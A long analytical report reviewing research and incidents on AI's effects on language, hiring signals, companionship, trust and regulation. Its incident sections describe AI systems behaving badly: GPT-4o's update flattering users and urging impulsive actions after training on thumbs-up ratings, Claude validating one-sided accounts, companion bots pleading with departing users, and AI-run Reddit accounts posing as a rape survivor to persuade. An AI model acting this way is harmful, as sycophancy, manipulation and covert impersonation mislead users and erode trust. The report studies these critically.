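A listener loses nothing when a speaker says "delve" instead of "explore". Harm to coordination would require a change like the one made by the hypothetical editor, which used "clearly" for both strong and weak claims. People can also cope with many private differences in meaning. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite research that found between 5 and 13 meanings for common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that others shared their own. Counts of fashionable words are therefore weak evidence of whether people understand each other, and evidence about the variety of ideas is more relevant.

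Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, studied English websites first archived between August 2022 and May 2025. By the end of that period, about 35% of new sites contained AI-written or AI-assisted text. These sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the other sites were, but both groups were still very varied, scoring 0.07 and 0.05 respectively on a scale where identical meanings score 1. The AI sites were also much more cheerful in tone.

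The same team found no significant link between the amount of AI text and either false claims or uniformity of style, although 83% of the American adults they surveyed believed that individual styles were disappearing. The lack of a significant link counts against the strongest fears, but 33 months of data are too few to rule out a moderate effect on style. The link with meaning may not be caused by AI text, because anything else that changed steadily over those months would show the same correlation.

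A petition website provides better evidence of cause and effect. In October 2023 Change.org gave everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Australians got it eleven weeks later. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, compared how petitions changed in Australia and in the other three countries. With the tool, petitions became 23% more similar to one another and about 50% longer. "Implement" and "establish" became much more common in petition titles, where "stop" and "let" had been the usual verbs.

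Independent raters thought that petitions written with access to the tool were better written and more persuasive, but these petitions were no more likely to attract ten signatures or a single comment. Perhaps the number of people willing to sign did not grow, so a general improvement in writing gave no petition an advantage. Officials who read petitions to learn what people want may also find it harder to tell one local complaint from another, though the study did not test this.

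Other evidence suggests that AI changes style more than ideas. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that AI made writing more uniform without changing its core content. The results may differ because a tool that edits a finished text can keep the writer's ideas, while one that drafts from a short description has to add others. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most such research compares purely human text with purely AI text, which exaggerates the effect if people usually mix the two.

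Abdulhai and colleagues cite several studies in which writers' styles converged even across different companies' models, so switching models may not restore much variety. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) argues from a formal model that assistants adapted to each writer can preserve variety under some conditions.

The convergence also appears across languages. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, identified the 20 words that GPT-4.1 mini most overused in each language and looked for them in news articles. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, these words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. On average, their frequency rose by 15%, while that of comparison words fell by 4.5%. In 24 languages, the overused words included verbs meaning "emphasise". AI may have written some of the text in the articles, so the rise does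 not show that journalists' own habits changed. Juzek also cites a study of English news that found more AI vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenisation.

Convergence can help people who write in a second language. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of the 2025 papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers had AI help, compared with 37% from countries where most people are. Before ChatGPT, papers from the first group contained far fewer of the uncommon words that LLMs use often, but by 2025 the difference had almost disappeared.

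Once readers take a word for a sign of AI, speakers of other varieties of English who have always used it may look like cheats. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) discusses a widely shared LinkedIn post that blamed ChatGPT's flowery style on its Nigerian annotators, and treats such complaints as a form of language policing. Some writers already seem to be avoiding "delve". Its use in biomedical abstracts fell from about 22 per million words in 2024 to 15 in early 2025, according to Anderson and colleagues.

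### What a tailored letter was worth

Job applications show more clearly what readers can lose, because employers used to treat the effort behind a tailored letter as a signal about the applicant. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024. Applicants on the site send a short letter and a price.

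Galdin and Silbert had an LLM score applicants' letters from 0 to 18. Most of the score depended on whether the applicant had read the advertisement, understood the task and avoided stock phrases. The rest covered skills, experience, grammar and tone. A letter that nearly matched another by the same applicant got no points for tailoring. The researchers then estimated how much less an applicant with a weaker letter had to charge to have the same chance of being hired as one with a stronger letter.

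| One standard deviation better on | Value before ChatGPT | Value after March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter score | $26 | $15 |
| Platform's reputation score | $28 | $46 |

These figures cover the applications that employers probably looked at. The fall for letters is steeper than it looks, because scores were more spread out by 2024. One extra point was worth about $9 before ChatGPT and about $3 afterwards.

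Two findings suggest that employers had valued the effort behind the letters more than the prose. Before ChatGPT, they paid more for applicants who tailored their letters, but not detectably more for those with good grammar or a professional tone, which an applicant could copy from one letter to the next. The same applicant also wrote a more tailored letter when they spent longer on it, although the average time was only a minute and a half. In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that writes the letter, and among letters written with it, the more tailored ones took less time.

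To estimate the effect on who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed cover letters from the model. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, partly because more able workers tend to charge more and could no longer show employers why they were worth it. Employers were about as well off as before, since they paid less for weaker work.

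These changes in hiring come from a simulation and have not been observed. The simulation assumes that letters become completely useless, though they still had some value in 2024. It also leaves out any other effects AI might have, such as making weaker programmers better at the job.

### Reputation in place of letters

Cui and colleagues examined what happened on the same platform in the five months after the tool appeared. As the link between tailored letters and callbacks weakened, the link between reputation scores and callbacks grew by 22%. They found no change in wages or the number of people hired, but they call this result preliminary, and who was hired could have changed even if the number did not.

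Employers gave less credit for tailoring even in letters that applicants wrote without the tool, because they could not tell who had used it. The drop was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar work.

Reputation is harder to fake than a cover letter, but Galdin and Silbert estimate that what employers can see on a profile, including reputation, explains only about 3% of the differences in applicants' ability. Reputation also favours people who have already been hired. Before ChatGPT, 71% of the applicants in their data had never won a job on the platform, and a good letter was one of the few ways they could stand out.

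Both studies cover Freelancer.com, a website for short freelance jobs where employers rarely know the applicants. A company filling a permanent post can hold interviews or set a test, though that takes more time than reading a letter. Employers on the site also had more to read after ChatGPT's release, as the average number of applications per job in Galdin and Silbert's data rose from 29 to 63.

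## Surveys and conversation logs on relationships with AI

Most participants in the trials of companion chatbots had never sought one out, whereas surveys and conversation logs cover people who chose to confide in AI, some of them for years. They can show how common such use is and what people talk about, but they are much weaker evidence of cause and effect.

### How many people use AI for company?

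Estimates of how many Americans use AI for companionship range from 4% to 72%, depending on whom researchers asked and what they counted. The highest comes from Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 teenagers, in which 72% said they had interacted with AI companions at least once and 52% said they did so a few times a month or more. The survey's definition included apps such as Character.AI and Replika, as well as ChatGPT or Claude when used as a companion, so teenagers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a chat about a bad day counted. The Pew Research Center instead asked teenagers about specific uses, and 16% said they used AI for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice, as Silberling (2026) reports in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*.

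Adults' answers vary in the same way. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users" in May 2026. The category included anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing themselves. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults, found that 10% used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reported that only 4% used them for companionship.

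| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Ages 13–17 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Pew, reported by Silberling | Teenagers | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Elon University | Adults online | Any of seven uses, including amusement | 27% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | All adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | All adults | Companionship | 4% |

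The two adult surveys give mostly similar results where their questions match. In the Elon survey (Rainie and Husser, 2026), 66% of companion users had used AI for entertainment, 32% to discuss their feelings, 20% when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. Companion users made up 27% of online adults, so about 9% of online adults discuss their feelings with AI, 5% turn to it when lonely and 2% use it for romance. The first two figures are close to Pew's 10% and 4%.

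The same people can answer differently depending on how a question is worded. When companion users in Elon's survey had to choose between three descriptions of AI, 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante, while 45% called it just a tool. When they were asked later in the survey whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said yes.

Young adults are much more likely than older ones to say they get emotional support or companionship from AI. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), the share who say they get emotional support falls from one in five adults under 30 to 13% of those aged 30 to 49 and 2% of those over 65. For companionship, it falls from 7% of adults under 30 to 1% of those over 65. Children confide in AI too. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, of whom 86%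 used some form of AI. Among those users, 37% had at some time discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, as had 29% of users aged 9 to 12. But 56% of all the children said they would talk to a trusted adult first about their feelings, while 32% chose a friend and 5% a chatbot.

Few people use AI for companionship mainly in an app built for it. Among companion users in the Elon survey, 54% used ChatGPT most and 27% Google's Gemini, compared with 1% for Character.AI. Rules that apply only to companion apps would miss most of this use. People may also carry their way of relating to AI from one product to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already had AI companions talk once a week with a plain chatbot. By the third week, they saw the chatbot much as they saw their own companion.

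Users mostly describe talking with AI as a good experience. In Elon's survey, 77% said they often or sometimes felt better after talking with AI, 16% said they felt worse, and 6% said it at times discouraged them from talking with other people. Adults in the Pew survey most often said that chatbots neither helped nor hurt their relationships. Among teenagers who used companions, 80% spent more time with real friends than with the companions, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). However, people may not notice a slow change in their own friendships, and the surveys did not include their friends.

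### A year with Character.AI

Among children who use AI daily, 54% feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who rarely or never use it. A single survey can't show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first, so Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed the same people twice. Between September 2024 and September 2025, they used Prolific to recruit 1,182 Americans who had been using Character.AI for more than a month. About a year later, 439 of them answered again.

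The researchers measured three kinds of engagement: how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how much they disclosed to them. They measured well-being with six statements, such as "I feel lonely". In the second survey only, they also asked how much time people spent with others in person.

People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely a year later to use them intensively (standardised coefficient 0.43), to use them for companionship (0.32) and to confide in them (0.28). A coefficient of 0.43 means that a person whose use was one standard deviation above average at the start would on average be 0.43 standard deviations above average a year later. People who had come mainly for companionship also used chatbots more intensively later on. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of engagement reinforce one another.

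The coefficient of 0.43 means that heavy users tended to remain heavier users than others, which can happen even if everyone cuts back. In fact, 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI altogether. Among the 331 who continued, though, the number who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

In the second survey, people who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, with coefficients from −0.14 to −0.17. People who spent more time with others had higher well-being, with coefficients of about 0.15. Multiplying the two gives the "indirect" association between chatbots and well-being that runs through time with other people:

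−0.15 × 0.15 ≈ −0.02

A person whose engagement is one SD higher would therefore have well-being about 0.02 SD lower by this route. For an average person, that is a drop of less than one percentile point. None of the month-long trials was large enough to detect an effect that small.

The paper says that lower in-person contact mainly explains the link between chatbots and well-being, but its estimates, taken at face value, attribute only between a quarter and a third of the link to in-person contact. After the researchers accounted for time with other people, the remaining association was −0.05 or −0.06, more than twice the indirect association through in-person contact. The remaining association was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that it is zero.

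### What the mediation model assumes

Calculations like this one are called mediation models, because one thing (time with people) is supposed to carry the effect of another (chatbots) to a third (well-being). The arithmetic works equally well whichever way the causes run. To interpret the result as an effect of chatbots, one has to assume that:

- chatbot use reduces time with people, rather than people using chatbots because they have nobody to see;
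- time with people raises well-being, rather than unhappy people staying at home;
- nothing else affects two or more of the three, such as an illness, a divorce or a move to a new city.

Zhang and colleagues adjusted for well-being in the first survey, so people who had been unhappy all along do not explain the result. But people whose lives changed during the year could still explain it. Suppose a woman moves away from her friends, sees fewer people, feels worse and starts talking to a chatbot in the evenings. She adds to all the correlations in the model, although the chatbot caused none of her troubles. If growing isolation had a correlation of 0.4 with chatbot use and −0.4 with time in company, those two would have a correlation of 0.4 × −0.4 = −0.16, about what the researchers found, even if neither affected the other.

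Researchers also can't tell from the model whether anyone's time with people fell, because the first survey had no question about it. With a third survey, they could check whether chatbot use rises before or after contact with friends falls.

The loss of 63% of participants could also have biased the results. Most of them had left Prolific, so the researchers could not contact them. At the start, those who returned had been less happy and had used chatbots less intensively than those who did not. If heavy users who found a job and new friends no longer had time for paid surveys, the heavy users who remained would be the isolated ones, and a link between chatbots and isolation would appear even if the original group had none. The loss could equally have hidden a stronger link. The researchers used a standard statistical correction based on who was likely to return, but acknowledge that it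 can't remove every such bias.

Zhang and colleagues point out that if chatbots replace some of a user's time with people, the user's friends or partner also lose company and support, and that such losses could weaken trust across a community. They did not test this, but it is the part of their argument most relevant to coordination.

### Emotional conversations with ChatGPT

Conversation logs avoid some problems of surveys because they record what people typed or said rather than what they remember. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab analysed more than 3 million conversations. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with its heaviest users, meaning anyone among the top 1,000 on any day of the study.

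An LLM classified the conversations, and no person read them. It used 25 classifiers in all. It first checked each conversation for five broad themes, such as loneliness or dependence. If it found one, it checked for narrower signs, such as the user seeking support or ChatGPT calling the user "honey" or "sweetie".

Even among about 6,000 of ChatGPT's heaviest users, emotional conversation was rare for most people. On most measures, a classifier flagged fewer than 1% of the typical heavy user's conversations as emotional. It regularly flagged conversations from the top tenth of these users, and for a few people it flagged more than half. Over three months, most heavy users' conversations stayed about as emotional or became less so, while a small group's became more emotional. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in those people's lives caused the increase.

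The study does not give a rate for ChatGPT users in general. It concentrated on voice, and in a separate sample most classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as typed ones. The researchers also surveyed 4,076 users, and those who called ChatGPT a friend tended to have more emotional conversations, which suggests the classifiers measured something real.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

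In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not their own, or act against their values. They call this "disempowerment".

One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as technical work. A stronger one then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three kinds.

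| What may be distorted | A severe case | Most common subject |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion, such as a government plot | What other people think or feel |
| Value judgements | The user leaves moral judgement to Claude | The character of people the user knows |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Personal relationships |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate and severe cases together appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software development, which made up some 40% of all use.

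These are rates of potential harm, because the researchers could seldom see what people did next. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief or acted on one, and in 0.018% they found signs that the user had done something they regretted. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then wrote that "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report regrets.

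The ratings are less precise than the reported decimals imply. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A rater who always answered "mild" would pass it for every conversation except the severe ones. The scale also counts regularly asking what to do as a moderate risk, though many people regularly ask friends or family for such advice. Without a comparison with human advisers, the study can't show that Claude distorts people's judgement more than friends do.

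In these conversations, Claude agreed with what users already believed more often than it made up facts, which it rarely did. For instance, it declared a partner a narcissist after hearing one side of the story. Similar flattering advice made people less willing to repair a quarrel in the trials by Cheng and colleagues, and these conversations show that such advice also occurs outside the laboratory.

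### How users rated the conversations

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Users apparently give Claude lower ratings for harm they notice, but those who have adopted a false belief have no reason to do so because they think it is true.

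This compares different conversations, so it doesn't show that users would have preferred the distorting reply to a better one. Someone asking about a break-up may be more generous with praise than someone whose code won't run, although Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject. They also tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score replies in training. On 360 invented conversations, its scores neither favoured nor penalised the distorting replies much. A company that wanted fewer such replies would therefore need to train against them deliberately.

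The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential stayed below 10%, but it grew between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time. But the overall increase was gradual, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed, or they may have become more willing to discuss their troubles.

### Trust in other people

People who distrust others might turn to a chatbot instead. There are hints of this in Elon's survey, where 39% of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people and 20% said AI was sometimes more reliable than friends or family. One user called it "my only real buddy that won't betray me". The least sociable respondents were about twice as likely as the most sociable to use AI when lonely (29% vs. 15%).

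Unsociable people are not necessarily distrustful, however, since a shy person may trust a few friends completely. Rainie and Husser asked how much people trusted AI, but not whether they thought most people could be trusted. In most conversations that showed at least moderate reliance on Claude, the user still had some human support, but in about a quarter that support had collapsed.

Suspicion that AI wrote a message could also damage trust, but a survey would be a poor way to test this. People may be quicker to suspect a colleague they already dislike, so suspicion and distrust would go together even if neither caused the other. Zhu and Molnar avoided this problem in an experiment by randomly varying what they told people about who had written an email. They found a large penalty when people were told AI had written the whole email, but a much smaller one when people were told only that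 it might have.

If readers assumed a 50% chance that any message was written with AI, and judged senders in proportion, everyone would face about half the full penalty, including people who wrote every word themselves. The suspicion would be more justified for some people than others. Sharma and colleagues, for example, describe users who had Claude write their romantic messages, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying.

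## Reported incidents and official responses

An incident is a single event that someone noticed and reported, whereas surveys and logs describe what many people do. An incident can prove that something happens, and sometimes how, but not how often or what would have happened otherwise. The incidents that become public tend to be blatant, and many accounts come from companies or research teams that have their own conduct to defend.

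### Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok began responding to unrelated questions on X with comments about "white genocide", a conspiracy theory that white South Africans are the victims of a campaign of extermination. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. SpaceDaily reported that another user asked how often HBO had changed its name and got a short answer followed by a rant. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

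xAI, the company behind Grok, ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes. It then said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every question, at about 3:15 that morning. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI says that the change got round its review process and promises further checks. It did not say what had happened to those responsible.

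Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had earlier accused South African leaders of pushing for genocide against white people, so many observers doubted that a rogue employee was solely responsible. When a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the subject, it replied that its creators had instructed it. This reply is weak evidence about who gave the order, because a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation for anything it has written. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Outsiders cannot check either explanation.

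The incident shows that a small change to a prompt can alter what an assistant tells the public within hours, without retraining. It is not known whether the replies changed anyone's mind, but they probably changed few, because a lecture on South Africa in reply to a baseball question invites suspicion. Users noticed this clumsy attempt within hours, but that is weak evidence of how quickly they would notice a subtle one, such as the covert arguments that Velez and colleagues tested.

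xAI also posted Grok's prompts online. Publication of this kind is useful: Tsirtsis and colleagues relied on X's published instructions when they traced a slant in Grok's explanations to one sentence. But a prompt reveals nothing about how a company trained the model, and readers have to trust that the published version is the one in use.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. This behaviour was an unintended result of training. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about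 a day.

The model's training combined several reward signals, such as whether replies were correct, helpful and safe. The update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not report a test that isolated the effect of the ratings, so they are a likely but unproven contributor.

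The company's checks before release are at least as informative:

- Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none that could have held up the release measured sycophancy.
- A small group of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI trusted the users over the testers and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people give flattering replies a thumbs up in training, they will probably also like a flattering model in a trial.

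The GPT-4o update is the closest real counterpart to the simulation in which Williams and colleagues trained a model on users' ratings. It shows that a leading company can make that mistake with a widely used product. The case was mild in one respect, because GPT-4o's flattery was obvious to ordinary users, whereas the simulated model learned to misbehave only with susceptible ones. Nobody has measured what people did on the updated model's advice during those few days.

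OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a proxy for users' interests, however. The company later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat it as a possible reason to block the release.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

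On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5, and discovered how attached some people were to the older model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post, which received 10,000 upvotes, in which a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

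OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026). Of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, 0.1% would be half a million. Small (2026) reports in *Entrepreneur* that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, and that one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband.

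*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from the first nine days of the August protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some posts did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, whose owners were writing for an audience and had reason to make their loss sound serious, so the percentages don't represent ChatGPT users in general.

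Many protesters also objected to how OpenAI had made the decision. Lai found that they talked about their right to choose, and Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found similar complaints in 61,846 posts up to March 2026. One complaint dated from September 2025, when OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked.

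The protesters had bonded with a general-purpose assistant that many of them also used for work. They found one another, organised, and made OpenAI reverse a decision within days. Both facts complicate the idea that attachment to AI isolates people. But the protesters' success also pressured OpenAI to keep a model that, by the company's own account, produced more unhealthy emotional reliance than its successor.

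### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI-run accounts join in without telling anyone. The accounts wrote 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder.

According to the moderators' announcement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the researchers used one language model to guess a poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and others to write a personalised reply based on those guesses. The researchers checked each comment for harm before it appeared. Even so, some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators add that the university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, and that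 the team switched to personalised ones without consulting the commission.

Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) reports that the researchers found the AI three to six times as successful as human commenters at changing people's views. This is much larger than AI's advantage over trained debaters in the paid experiments, but it is hard to interpret. The team decided not to publish its results, so others can't examine the comparison. People on this forum have also asked to hear the other side, which removes the main obstacle to persuasion in ordinary life. And some comments relied on invented experiences, so their success can't be credited to argument alone.

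The invented experiences may have done more damage than the arguments, because forum readers normally treat a stranger's story as first-hand evidence. Real survivors who post there now will have readers who know that AI wrote some of the earlier survivor stories. The moderators similarly wrote, "Community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals." No one has measured whether members now trust each other less.

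The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, but its ethics commission considered the risks minimal and the findings important. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers had argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible. Velez and colleagues later avoided this problem by including a general warning in their consent form.

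### Russian and Iranian campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two political campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. One campaign, which was Russian, aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, under a fictitious director. The centre's local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for, and they produced most of its original research themselves.

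OpenAI rates such campaigns on a six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far they spread beyond their own accounts. A Category 2 campaign, for example, is active on several platforms, but few real people pick up its content. Most campaigns OpenAI has reported rate a 1 or 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026).

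The high Russian score is based on a few episodes. During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators released a fake recording of a state water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that in Peru, the operators claimed to have impersonated an education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A local outlet reported on one event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban on Bandera's admirers.

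A denial shows that a rumour reached officials, but not how many residents of La Paz believed it or acted on it, and the denial itself may have limited the harm. OpenAI learned of some of these operations from progress reports that the operators used ChatGPT to write for their superiors. It found that the operators sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. OpenAI looked for outside confirmation, but it can see only campaigns that use its products.

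The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, although the articles often drew little response. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

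This fits the old objection that attention is scarcer than text. Comments from unknown accounts mostly went unread, while the articles reached readers through editors they already trusted. The campaigns also used AI differently. The Russians used ChatGPT mostly for office work, and AI-generated material was a small part of what they produced. The Iranians used it to write English good enough for real publications. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, thinks they would have struggled to do this a few years earlier.

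### Lawsuits over companion chatbots

The most serious allegations concern young people who died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, alleging that a Character.AI chatbot had drawn him into a dependent relationship and failed to protect him. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle her case and several others.

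The parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, and the company denied responsibility for his death. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that November. Small reports that by February 2026 the company faced several wrongful-death suits that mentioned GPT-4o.

Unlike most reports of harm, these cases include a written record of what the chatbot told the user. The record can show that the chatbot encouraged someone in danger when it should have directed them to help. It is much harder to establish whether the person would otherwise have lived. The number of lawsuits does not show how much chatbots raise the risk either, because a service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are in crisis whatever it does. A court can still hold a company liable for carelessness in one case without knowing either of these things, but a settlement ends the case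 before the court decides on liability.

Character.AI capped use by under-18s at two hours a day, then moved to end open-ended chats for them, according to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026). Many young users expressed panic and grief on its forums. Their reaction suggests that some relied heavily on their companions, and that removing a companion abruptly can itself cause distress.

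### Laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, signed on 13 October 2025 and in force since January 2026, also requires suicide-prevention procedures and disclosure that the chatbot is not human, with regular reminders for minors. California defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs, so the law may apply to general-purpose assistants, where most use for companionship takes place.

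Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have restricted minors' access to AI companions. He argued that the state can't prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them away from it. Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025), an opinion essay, argues that disclosure will probably achieve little, because people who know they are talking to software still form attachments. The #Keep4o protesters, who knew GPT-4o was software, are an example.

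Neither state's law does much about the attention incentive. An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to stop their chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards that encourage heavy use, but legislators removed this requirement. China's internet regulator went further in draft rules on human-like AI services, which it published for comment in December 2025. The draft barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact or create dependence. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and prohibited companions from obstructing users who want to leave. The last rule would cover the pleading replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in five companion apps.

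### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models are expected to assess and reduce four systemic risks. One is harmful manipulation, which the code describes as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Developers who follow the code therefore have to consider persuasion before anyone proves the significant harm that Article 5 of the AI Act requires.

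The word "strategic" fits a covert political campaign better than a model whose flattery nobody planned. The code also deals with risks from the model itself, whereas the Grok incident came from an instruction someone added afterwards. The Bennett School essay finds a further gap in the AI Act, whose rules on emotion recognition cover biometric data, such as faces and voices, but not what people type to an AI companion.

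| Rule | Persuasion | Mediation | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Only by disclosing that the user is talking to AI | Not covered | Reminders and crisis procedures |
| California's SB 243 | Only by disclosing that the user is talking to AI | Not covered | Reminders and crisis procedures, with extra protection for minors |
| China's 2025 draft | Covers emotional manipulation by human-like services | Not covered | Covers dependence, long sessions and obstructed exits |
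| EU code of practice | Covers large-scale manipulation by the most advanced models | Covered only if it amounts to such manipulation | Mostly not covered |

The rules address the kinds of incidents that prompted them, such as deaths and foreign propaganda campaigns, which have identifiable victims and a company or government to blame. Mediation has produced no comparable case, and none of these rules would stop a company from selling the hypothetical editor.
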